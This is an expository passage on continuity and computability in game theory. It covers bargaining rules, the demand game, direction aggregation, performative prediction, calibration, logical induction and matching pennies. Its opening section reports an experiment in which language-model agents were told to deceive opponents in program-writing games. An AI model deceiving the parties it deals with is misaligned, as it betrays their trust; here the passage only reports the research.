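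In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of ten runs had ten stages, and in each stage the two programs played ten rounds. The programs could read each other's current code while playing, and each agent saw its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive their opponent if that helped.

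The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of Tit for Tat. The agents still responded to each other's code, but mostly when writing their next program. Another model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where more successful types of agent became more common, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their score came to dominate the population.

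The experiment doesn't show how much reading code contributed to cooperation. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward cooperation and punish defection using only its opponent's earlier moves. In the single-round game that Tennenholtz, Barasz and Critch study, a program has no earlier moves to respond to.

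## What does continuity rule out in bargaining?

Tennenholtz's theorem allows many divisions of the gains from cooperation, so agents that read each other's code still have to settle on one. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem*, the 1950 paper that founded modern bargaining theory, assumes that each party can compare its own desires accurately and fully knows the other's preferences. Agents that receive only approximations do not meet these assumptions.

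A bargaining problem consists of the set of payoff pairs (*x*, *y*) that the parties can reach together and a *disagreement point*, the payoffs they get if talks fail. The set is convex if the parties can agree on lotteries. A *bargaining rule* is a function that picks one pair from each problem. When each party applies the rule to its own measurements of the problem, a jump in the rule can make their claims incompatible.

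### One problem, two rules

Suppose party 1 and party 2 can reach any payoffs *x* and *y*, respectively, with *x*/*a* + *y* ≤ 1, and both get nothing if talks fail. Party 1 can then get at most *a*, and party 2 at most 1.

The *utilitarian* rule maximises the sum *x* + *y*. It gives everything to party 1 if *a* > 1 and to party 2 if *a* < 1. If *a* = 1, every full division has the same sum. Nash's rule maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is *xy* here. On the line *x*/*a* + *y* = 1, this product is *x*(1 − *x*/*a*), which is largest at *x* = *a*/2, so the outcome is (*a*/2, 1/2).

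Suppose *a* is 1, but party 1 reads it as 1.001 and party 2 reads it as 0.999. Under the utilitarian rule, each party concludes that it should get everything, so together they claim about twice what is available. If the readings were swapped, each would leave everything to the other. Under Nash's rule, party 1 claims 0.5005 and party 2 claims 0.5, which is too much by only 0.0005. The Nash claims fit if each party claims 0.001 less than it calculates, but no small reduction makes the utilitarian claims fit.

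A single arbitrator could still use the utilitarian rule, because the harm comes from two parties making the choice separately. If the arbitrator chooses the wrong side when *a* is 1.001, the sum falls by only 0.001, just as a wrong choice near the tie in matching pennies loses little.

### Which rules are continuous?

Two bargaining problems are close if their disagreement points are close and every feasible payoff pair in each problem is close to some feasible pair in the other.

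| Rule | Choice | Payoffs in the example | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | (*a*/2, 1/2) | Yes, if both parties can gain |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most each could get | (*a*/2, 1/2) | Yes, if both can gain and can discard payoff |
| Egalitarian | Largest equal gains | *a*/(1 + *a*) each | Yes, if the parties can discard payoff |
| Utilitarian | Largest sum of payoffs | Everything to one party unless *a* = 1 | No |

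Nash's rule is one of the bargaining rules that waste nothing, give neither party less than it would get without agreement, do not depend on the units in which each party measures its payoff, and keep the same outcome when other options are removed. De Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983) describe all such rules in *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions*. Each one either maximises *x*ᵗ*y*¹⁻ᵗ for some *t* between 0 and 1, with payoffs measured from the disagreement point, or is one of two rules that give one party as much as possible without waste. Only the rules that maximise *x*ᵗ*y*¹⁻ᵗ are continuous.

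For example, suppose both parties can get 1 at the same time. Any rule that wastes nothing then gives each of them 1. Now suppose the options change slightly, so that party 2 can still get 1 if party 1 gets 0.999, but gets nothing if party 1 gets 1. The rule that favours party 1 then raises party 1's payoff from 0.999 to 1, which lowers party 2's from 1 to 0. Nash's rule gives them 0.999 and 1.

The condition that both parties can gain is necessary for continuity. In the triangle above, Nash's rule gives party 2 a payoff of 1/2 however small *a* is. In a rectangle where party 1 can get up to *a* while party 2 gets up to 1, it gives party 2 a payoff of 1. As *a* approaches 0, both sets shrink to the same line, so no choice of payoffs on that line would make the rule continuous. An agent that cannot tell whether the other party has anything to gain has a similar problem to a program that cannot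 tell whether it is dividing by 0.

When both agents can gain, only one point maximises the product of their gains, so a program can compute it from approximations. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) notes that the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of bits of accuracy, provided that a program can quickly check whether given payoffs are feasible and, if they aren't, find a constraint they violate.

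*Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) uses the known result that rules dividing gains in a fixed proportion, including the egalitarian rule, are continuous. Continuity requires that the parties can discard payoff. Suppose they cannot, and the possible payoffs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). The egalitarian rule gives each party 1. If the last corner moves to (1, 0.999), the only equal payoffs left are (0, 0), so the rule gives each party 0. The continuity of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule follows from the egalitarian case, because it becomes the egalitarian rule once we rescale payoffs so that the most each party could get is 1.

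The same rescaling does not make the utilitarian rule continuous. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) adds the point (1, ε) to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For any small ε > 0, the utilitarian rule chooses (1, ε), while the other three rules stay close to (1/2, 1/2). If we add (ε, 1) instead, the utilitarian rule gives nearly everything to party 2.

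Continuity helps only if the parties use the same rule. Steinerberger finds the problem on which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules differ most, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1/2, 1) and (0, 1). Nash's rule chooses (1/2, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses (2/3, 2/3). If party 1 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and claims 2/3, while party 2 follows Nash and claims 1, the claims are incompatible even if both parties have measured the problem perfectly.

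Nash's product also works less well for dividing burdens. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) reports that the product gives a single division of goods that varies continuously with the parties' preferences, but that the corresponding method for unwanted items often allows many divisions with very different consequences for the parties.

### The demand game

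In Nash's *demand game*, each party demands a payoff. If both demands can be met, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose they are dividing a total of 1 and party 2 demands 0.4. Party 1 gets 0.6 by demanding 0.6 and nothing by demanding 0.6001. Every division of the full amount is therefore an equilibrium.

If a party knows the other's demand to within 0.001, it can keep the total from exceeding 1 by demanding 0.001 less than what seems to be left, and it loses at most 0.002. But a referee that receives only approximations cannot confirm that the total is at most 1 when the demands add up to exactly 1, as they do in each of these equilibria. If the referee tosses coins and always reaches a decision, its probability of accepting the demands must vary continuously with them.

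Nash also smoothed the jump in the demand game, but for a different reason, which was to choose among the game's many equilibria. He did this in the 1953 published version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), which derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of negotiation.

We can see how this works in the example. Let *s* = *x*/*a* + *y*, so that the demands are feasible when *s* is at most 1. Let *h*(*s*) be the probability that the referee accepts them. It is 1 up to *s* = 1, and beyond that it is exp(−(*s* − 1)²/ε), which falls quickly if ε is small. The parties' expected payoffs are *x*·*h*(*s*) and *y*·*h*(*s*). In equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its demand slightly, so both derivatives are 0:

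*h* + (*x*/*a*)*h*′ = 0 and *h* + *y*·*h*′ = 0.

Therefore *x*/*a* = *y* = −*h*/*h*′. With this *h*, the equations give *s*(*s* − 1) = ε. As ε approaches 0, *s* approaches 1 and the demands approach (*a*/2, 1/2), Nash's solution. For *a* = 1 and ε = 0.01, each party demands about 0.505, and the referee accepts with probability about 99%.

Rasmusen gives the intuition in a related model, where a party with a larger share loses more if talks break down and so has less reason to be tough.

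Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, give a general proof based on work by Eric van Damme. The proof starts with the demands *x* and *y* that maximise *x*·*y*·*h*. With *y* fixed, this *x* also maximises *x*·*h*, so party 1 cannot do better. The same holds for party 2, so the demands are an equilibrium. As the smoothing shrinks, they approach the feasible point with the largest *x*·*y*.

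Some smoothed games have other equilibria. Suppose the parties are dividing 1, and the probability of acceptance falls in a straight line from 1 to almost 0 as the total rises from 1 to 1.01. Demands of 0.9 and 0.1 are still an equilibrium. If party 2 asks for 0.101, the referee accepts with a probability of about 90%, and party 2's expected payoff falls from 0.1 to about 0.091. But every permitted smoothing has an equilibrium near Nash's solution. No other division has this property, since the bell-shaped smoothing above has only one equilibrium.

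Duman and Trockel object that the permitted kind of smoothing already treats the parties symmetrically. If party 1's payoff is *x*·*h*^(3/4) and party 2's is *y*·*h*^(3/2), the same calculation gives party 1 two thirds of the total. Every weighted version of Nash's rule has a smoothing of this sort that singles it out. The objection is correct, but these payoffs give the parties different chances of success from the same pair of demands. The chances are equal if one referee accepts or rejects both demands together, so the equal division depends on this shared risk as well as on continuity.

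### Combining two directions

Sometimes no continuous bargaining rule is fair. Suppose two agents are carrying an object together, and each prefers a compass direction. A rule *F* combines their preferences *p* and *q* into one direction. A fair rule should treat the agents alike, so *F*(*p*, *q*) = *F*(*q*, *p*), and follow them when they agree, so *F*(*p*, *p*) = *p*. Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1980 that no continuous rule does both. *Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox* (2016) states the theorem for spheres of any dimension, including the circle of compass directions, which is a one-dimensional sphere.

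For two agents and a circle, we can prove it by counting turns:

- Start with both preferences pointing north. Turn *p* clockwise through a full circle while *q* stays north. The result moves continuously and ends where it started, so it makes some whole number *k* of turns, with anticlockwise turns counted as negative.
- Then turn *q* through a full circle while *p* stays north. Since the rule treats the agents alike, the result makes *k* turns again, for a total of 2*k*.
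- Now start again and turn *p* and *q* together. The result has to follow them, so it makes exactly one turn.

We can gradually change the separate turns into the joint turn by starting *q* earlier and earlier, until both move together. The number of turns the result makes is always a whole number and cannot jump during this change, so it stays the same. This means 2*k* = 1, which is impossible.

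The obvious compromise, halfway along the shorter arc, can fail when two agents' preferences are nearly opposite. If one agent prefers north and the other prefers 179°, the result is 89.5°, almost due east. If the second agent prefers 181°, it is 270.5°, almost due west. If the agents measure each other's preferences separately, a small difference in their measurements could lead them to choose nearly opposite directions.

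*Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* (2017) describes continuity as the characteristic requirement of this approach to collective choice. A designer of computable agents is less free to drop the requirement, because any program that computes a direction from *p* and *q* alone is continuous.

One solution is to restrict which preferences the agents can have. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) reports a result by Chichilnisky and Heal that a suitable rule exists essentially when the space of preferences is *contractible*, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. An arc is contractible, unlike a full circle, so if both agents prefer directions between west and east by way of north, they can average the angles. Removing a single direction from the circle is also enough in principle, but it can give strange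 results. If no one may prefer exactly north, the average of 1° and 359° is 180°, due south, even though both agents prefer nearly north.

The agents can also report how strongly they care. Each preference is then an arrow of length at most 1, and the rule averages the arrows. Equally strong opposite preferences cancel out, so the result has no direction.

Randomising also works. The agents toss a coin and follow *p* on heads and *q* on tails. The probabilities vary continuously with the preferences, and the rule treats both agents alike and follows their shared preference when they agree. The agents must use the same coin, or one may follow *p* while the other follows *q*. A designer who gives up equal treatment can let one agent decide.

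### Ultimatums and delay

An ultimatum is a threshold rule, such as accepting any offer worth at least 0.4 of the total and otherwise ending the talks. A proposer who knows this rule offers exactly 0.4. However, a computable responder that receives only approximations to the offer's value cannot decide whether an offer of exactly 0.4 meets the threshold. An economic model that predicts agreement at exactly 0.4 therefore gives the responder an ability that no computable agent has.

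The responder doesn't need this ability to make the threat effective. Suppose it always accepts offers of 0.4 or more, and its probability of accepting falls by two percentage points for each 0.01 below that. The proposer expects 0.6 from offering 0.4, about 0.598 from offering 0.39, and 0.56 from offering 0.3, so it still does best by offering 0.4. This response is continuous. It is also safer, because if the proposer offers 0.399 by mistake, the responder still accepts with probability 0.998, whereas an exact ultimatum would leave both parties with nothing.

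Continuity does not determine whether the other party believes a threat. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, doubt that parties can generally commit to a final offer, because a party whose ultimatum fails would often do better to keep talking. Their objection also applies to the gradual threat, since carrying out that threat also means rejecting some offers that are better than nothing. The objection is weaker when designers submit fixed programs, as in program equilibrium.

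Continuity matters more in models where the whole outcome depends on an exact comparison. Binmore and colleagues describe one in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide 1, and each pays a fixed cost for every round of delay. If the costs are 0.010 for party 1, who makes the first offer, and 0.011 for party 2, party 1 gets everything. If we swap the costs, party 1 gets only 0.010. With equal costs, there are many equilibria, and some involve delay. Agents that estimate these costs separately may each expect to be the stronger party.

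The jump disappears if delay instead reduces the value of an agreement at a constant rate. When the time between offers is very short, party 1's share is close to ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the parties' discount rates. With rates of 10% and 11%, party 1 gets about 0.52, and swapping the rates lowers this to about 0.48. The share is still hard to compute for two extremely patient parties, because it depends on the ratio of two numbers close to 0.

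### When both parties have the same numbers

These jumps cause no problem if the parties work from the same finite data. If a contract states that *a* is 1001/1000, both agents can apply the utilitarian rule exactly and agree that party 1 gets everything. They also need a rule for ties, such as an equal split when *a* is exactly 1.

Agents that obtain finite data separately can still make incompatible claims, as they did with the readings 1.001 and 0.999. Agents that can communicate can avoid this by exchanging offers as finite texts. If one agent proposes a payoff of 0.5005 for itself and the other accepts, both have the same number.

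Rounding can create a different problem. Binmore and colleagues note that if two equally patient parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and each round of delay reduces its value by less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium outcome. They think this rarely matters, because people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses Nash's solution to study cooperation between agents whose decisions are correlated but who may be too far apart to communicate. Without exchanging offers, each agent has to work out the division from its own estimates of what the others want and can do. The model assumes that some agreement benefits everyone, which is the condition under which Nash's rule is continuous. Agents with slightly different estimates would then choose slightly different divisions, whereas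 under the utilitarian rule they could favour entirely different parties.

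## When can a prediction survive being read by the agent it predicts?

A forecast can change the behaviour it describes if the agent reads it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts a road will be clear, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it up. A video platform's prediction that people will like a video can instead help make itself true, because the platform then displays the video prominently and people are more likely to watch it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this feedback makes accurate economic forecasts impossible.

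### When the reaction is continuous

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when a public forecast can still come true. In the same year, Herbert Simon asked this about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind. They all found that a public forecast can still come true if people's reaction to it is continuous.

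Let *R*(*p*) be the probability that an agent attends a meeting after reading that it will attend with probability *p*. The forecast is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*. The difference *R*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* = 0 and at most 0 when *p* = 1. If *R* is continuous, the difference therefore equals 0 for some *p* in [0, 1], and the forecast with that *p* is correct.

Suppose *R*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. A forecast of 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.55, so it is too low, and a forecast of 0.7 leads to 0.65, so it is too high. A forecast of 0.6 leads to a probability of 0.6, so it is correct.

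Now suppose the agent is certain to attend if the forecast is below 0.6 and certain to stay away otherwise. Only a forecast of 0 or 1 could then be correct, but 0 makes the agent attend and 1 makes it stay away, so no forecast is correct.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors, including Henshel (1995), think the 1954 theorem rarely applies because real reactions are seldom continuous. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) offers the example of school counsellors, who often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold.

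Jumps by individuals matter less in a large group. If 1,000 voters each switch sides at a different threshold, the result changes by only 0.1 percentage points at a time, so some forecast is within 0.1 points of the result. A large group doesn't help if all the voters have the same threshold. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that in models of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

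### What a computable agent does near 0.6

As with the 0.9 instruction, a computable agent that receives only approximations to the forecast cannot follow the 0.6 rule exactly. If it stays away when the forecast is 0.6, it also stays away for some forecasts slightly below 0.6.

Suppose the agent instead uses a ramp. It always attends if the forecast *p* is below 0.59, never attends if *p* is above 0.61, and attends with probability 50(0.61 − *p*) in between. Setting this probability equal to *p* gives a correct forecast of 30.5/51, or about 0.598. A correct forecast exists for any computable agent that always decides and whose probability of attending depends only on the forecast, because that probability must vary continuously with the forecast. The probability can also vary continuously for a deterministic agent that reads a noisy measurement of the forecast, if the noise is spread out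 smoothly.

But a steep reaction requires a very precise forecast. If the forecaster announces 0.6 instead of the correct 0.598, the agent attends with probability 0.5. The forecast must be within about 0.0002 of the correct one to come within 0.01 of the agent's actual probability of attending.

None of this applies if the forecaster publishes the forecast as a finite text. An agent that reads "0.598" can compare it exactly with 0.6 and attend with certainty, which makes the forecast wrong. Any other published number would also be wrong. For forecasts in this form, the critics of the 1954 theorem are right that a reaction can change discontinuously.

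### Finding a correct forecast

Perdomo points out that the 1954 papers prove a correct forecast exists but give no efficient way to find one. As with fixed points in general, no single program finds a correct forecast for every computable reaction *R*. But a program that can compute *R* can find a nearly correct forecast by trying finer and finer grids of fractions until it finds a *p* for which *R*(*p*) is within 0.01 of *p*.

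A forecaster that does not know *R* can publish a forecast, observe how often agents attend, and publish that rate as the next forecast. If *R*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p* and the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, and the distance to 0.6 halves each time. With the ramp, a first forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.5, and the forecasts then alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same process in machine learning, where a model can change the data on which its developers later retrain it. The study of this process is called *performative prediction*. One of its main theorems guarantees that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the attendance example, the forecasts converge if *R* changes by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of any change in the forecast.

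Some reactions make several forecasts correct, so the forecaster's choice among them affects what happens. If the outcome has probability *R*(*p*) = *p*²(3 − 2*p*) after a forecast of *p*, the forecasts 0, 1/2 and 1 are all correct. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would choose 0 or 1, because the outcome is then certain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers forecasters that instead repeatedly choose the best forecast for the current outcome probabilities, treating those probabilities as fixed. In this example, such a forecaster ends up near 0 if it starts at 0.4 and near 1 if it starts at 0.6. The paper suggests that an AI system built this way could be safer, because it would not choose among correct forecasts in pursuit of a goal.

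### Calibration

A forecaster that makes many forecasts can aim to be right on average. The forecaster is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and similarly for every other probability it forecasts.

Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985 that every deterministic forecasting method is miscalibrated on some sequence of events. An opponent that can compute the forecasts can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. For any given forecast, the event's actual frequency is then at least 50 percentage points away. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) shows that the sequences on which a given method fails are typical in a topological sense. The sequences on which every computable method fails are also typical in this sense, although any computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of 0.

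In 1998 Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated against any opponent if it chooses its forecasts at random and the opponent has to act before seeing them. This guarantee fails for an agent that reads the forecast first. Suppose the forecaster announces 59.99% with probability 0.6 and 60.01% with probability 0.4. An agent that follows the 0.6 rule attends 60% of the time, which is almost the same as the average forecast. But it attends every time the forecast is 59.99% and never when it is 60.01%, so neither forecast is calibrated.

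Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, argue that judging nearly identical forecasts separately is too strict. In their example, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Each forecast is far off, but it rains on 90 of the 300 days overall, or 30%. *Smooth calibration* compares weighted averages of nearby forecasts with weighted averages of the outcomes. For example, another forecast's weight can fall linearly from 1 to 0 as its distance grows from 0 to some δ. The resulting score varies continuously with the forecasts.

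Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic method can keep this score below any chosen positive level in the long run, even if the opponent sees each forecast before acting. The method needs data from only a fixed number of past days. Against the 0.6 rule, a forecaster can announce 59.99% on three days out of every five and 60.01% on the other two.

If the agent's reaction is fixed and continuous, most forecasts from a smoothly calibrated method must be close to correct. Such a method therefore finds approximate fixed points, a problem Foster and Hart connect to the complexity class PPAD. They also use it to build a procedure for playing repeated games that keeps the players close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every period. The corresponding procedure based on ordinary calibration guarantees only that average play approaches correlated equilibria.

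### Betting against a forecaster

In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer test forecasts by letting a sceptic bet against them. When the forecast is *p*, the sceptic buys *S*(*p*) tickets at *p* each, and each ticket pays 1 if the event happens. A negative *S*(*p*) means the sceptic sells tickets.

If *S* is continuous and the forecaster knows it in advance, the forecaster can prevent the sceptic from ever gaining. It announces a *p* for which *S*(*p*) = 0, if there is one. Otherwise, *S* is always positive or always negative. If it is always positive, the forecaster announces 1, so the tickets cost as much as they can pay. If it is always negative, the forecaster announces 0, so the sceptic has to give the tickets away.

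A sceptic with a discontinuous strategy can do better, for example by buying one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and selling one otherwise. If Oakes and Dawid's opponent controls the event, this sceptic gains at least 0.5 in every round. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues point out in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* that computable betting strategies must be continuous by Brouwer's principle. A computable sceptic that receives only approximations to the forecasts therefore cannot use this strategy.

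If the forecaster randomises and the opponent acts before seeing which forecast was drawn, the forecaster can also defend itself against discontinuous strategies. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives this from the continuous case by smoothing the sceptic's strategy. For a binary event, the forecaster needs to randomise between at most two forecasts, which can be as close together as desired.

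Perdomo applies these methods to agents that react to forecasts in any way, including by thresholds. The forecaster runs an online forecasting algorithm for *n* rounds. After that, it makes each new forecast with a rule picked at random from the *n* rules it used. For any finite list of continuous tests, the error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*.

However, a forecast can pass these tests without being useful. In Perdomo's example, the event happens with probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster that randomises equally between 0.5 and a slightly higher number can pass every continuous test as closely as desired. Its mean squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any fixed forecast can do here. If it always announced 0, the event would happen with probability 0.01, and the error would also be 0.01.

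### Continuous traders in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016) uses a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The paper constructs prices that no efficiently computable trader can *exploit*, where exploiting them roughly means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

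The amount a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the price. Otherwise, a trader could exploit a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The trader would buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price. It would always make a profit, so no price would stop it from trading.

The paper therefore allows only traders whose trades vary continuously with the prices. Each trader submits formulas that combine prices and fractions using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and a safe form of division. For example, a trader might buy 100(0.5 − *p*) shares at price *p*, where a negative number means selling. This trader makes no trade when the price is 50 cents.

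Each day, the algorithm combines the traders it is considering into one. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there are prices at which this combined trader cannot gain, because for each statement it either makes no trade, buys at $1 or sells at $0. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices.

These prices prevent profitable trading, but they don't correctly predict whether the self-referential statement is true. If its price is exactly 50 cents, the statement is false. *Logical Induction* considers one such statement for each day and proves that the statements' prices converge to 50 cents. To profit from them, a trader would have to distinguish prices ever closer to 50 cents.

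The final prices are fractions, so an ordinary program that read them could change its trades abruptly at 50 cents. Being computable therefore doesn't make the traders continuous, and this market requires continuity as a separate rule. The paper interprets the rule as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices.

### Two predictors of equal power

In matching pennies, each player wants to predict the other without being predictable. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) studies a version in which each player commits in advance to an infinite sequence of moves that eventually repeats. The length of the repeating part, called the period, measures the player's computing power. The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0, and a player's payoff is their long-run average per round.

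If both players must play sequences with the same period, no pair of sequences is close to an equilibrium. In any pair, one player earns at most 1/2 on average and could gain at least 1/2 by switching to a sequence with the same period that wins every round. Longer periods do not reduce this gain.

If the periods differ, the players can come close to an equilibrium. Suppose the row player repeats heads, tails and the column player repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, each move in one pattern meets each move in the other exactly once, so the players do as well as if they had randomised independently, and each wins half the time. The row player could win two thirds of the time by always showing tails, which is a gain of 1/6. The players can bring the largest possible gain as close to zero as they like by using longer periods that differ by one.

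Li and Deng consider players whose periods grow without limit while the relative difference between the periods shrinks to 0. They prove that such players can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their periods differ.

The result changes if players may also use periods shorter than their maximum. In matching pennies, one player can then always gain at least 1/3, whatever the maximum periods are. Suppose player 1's period is at least as long as player 2's. If player 1 earns less than 2/3, it can switch to player 2's period and win every round. Otherwise, player 2 earns at most 1/3 and can raise this to at least 2/3 by reversing all its moves.

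Li and Deng interpret the lack of an equilibrium as trade, because the players always have a reason to change their strategies. But their model contains no market, and the players neither learn from each other's moves nor randomise. If each player chose its repeating pattern by tossing a fair coin for every move, each would expect to win half the time whatever the other did, so this would be an equilibrium whether or not their periods were equal. Two best responders that share a reflective oracle can reach equilibrium in the same way, because the oracle's random answers make their moves unpredictable.
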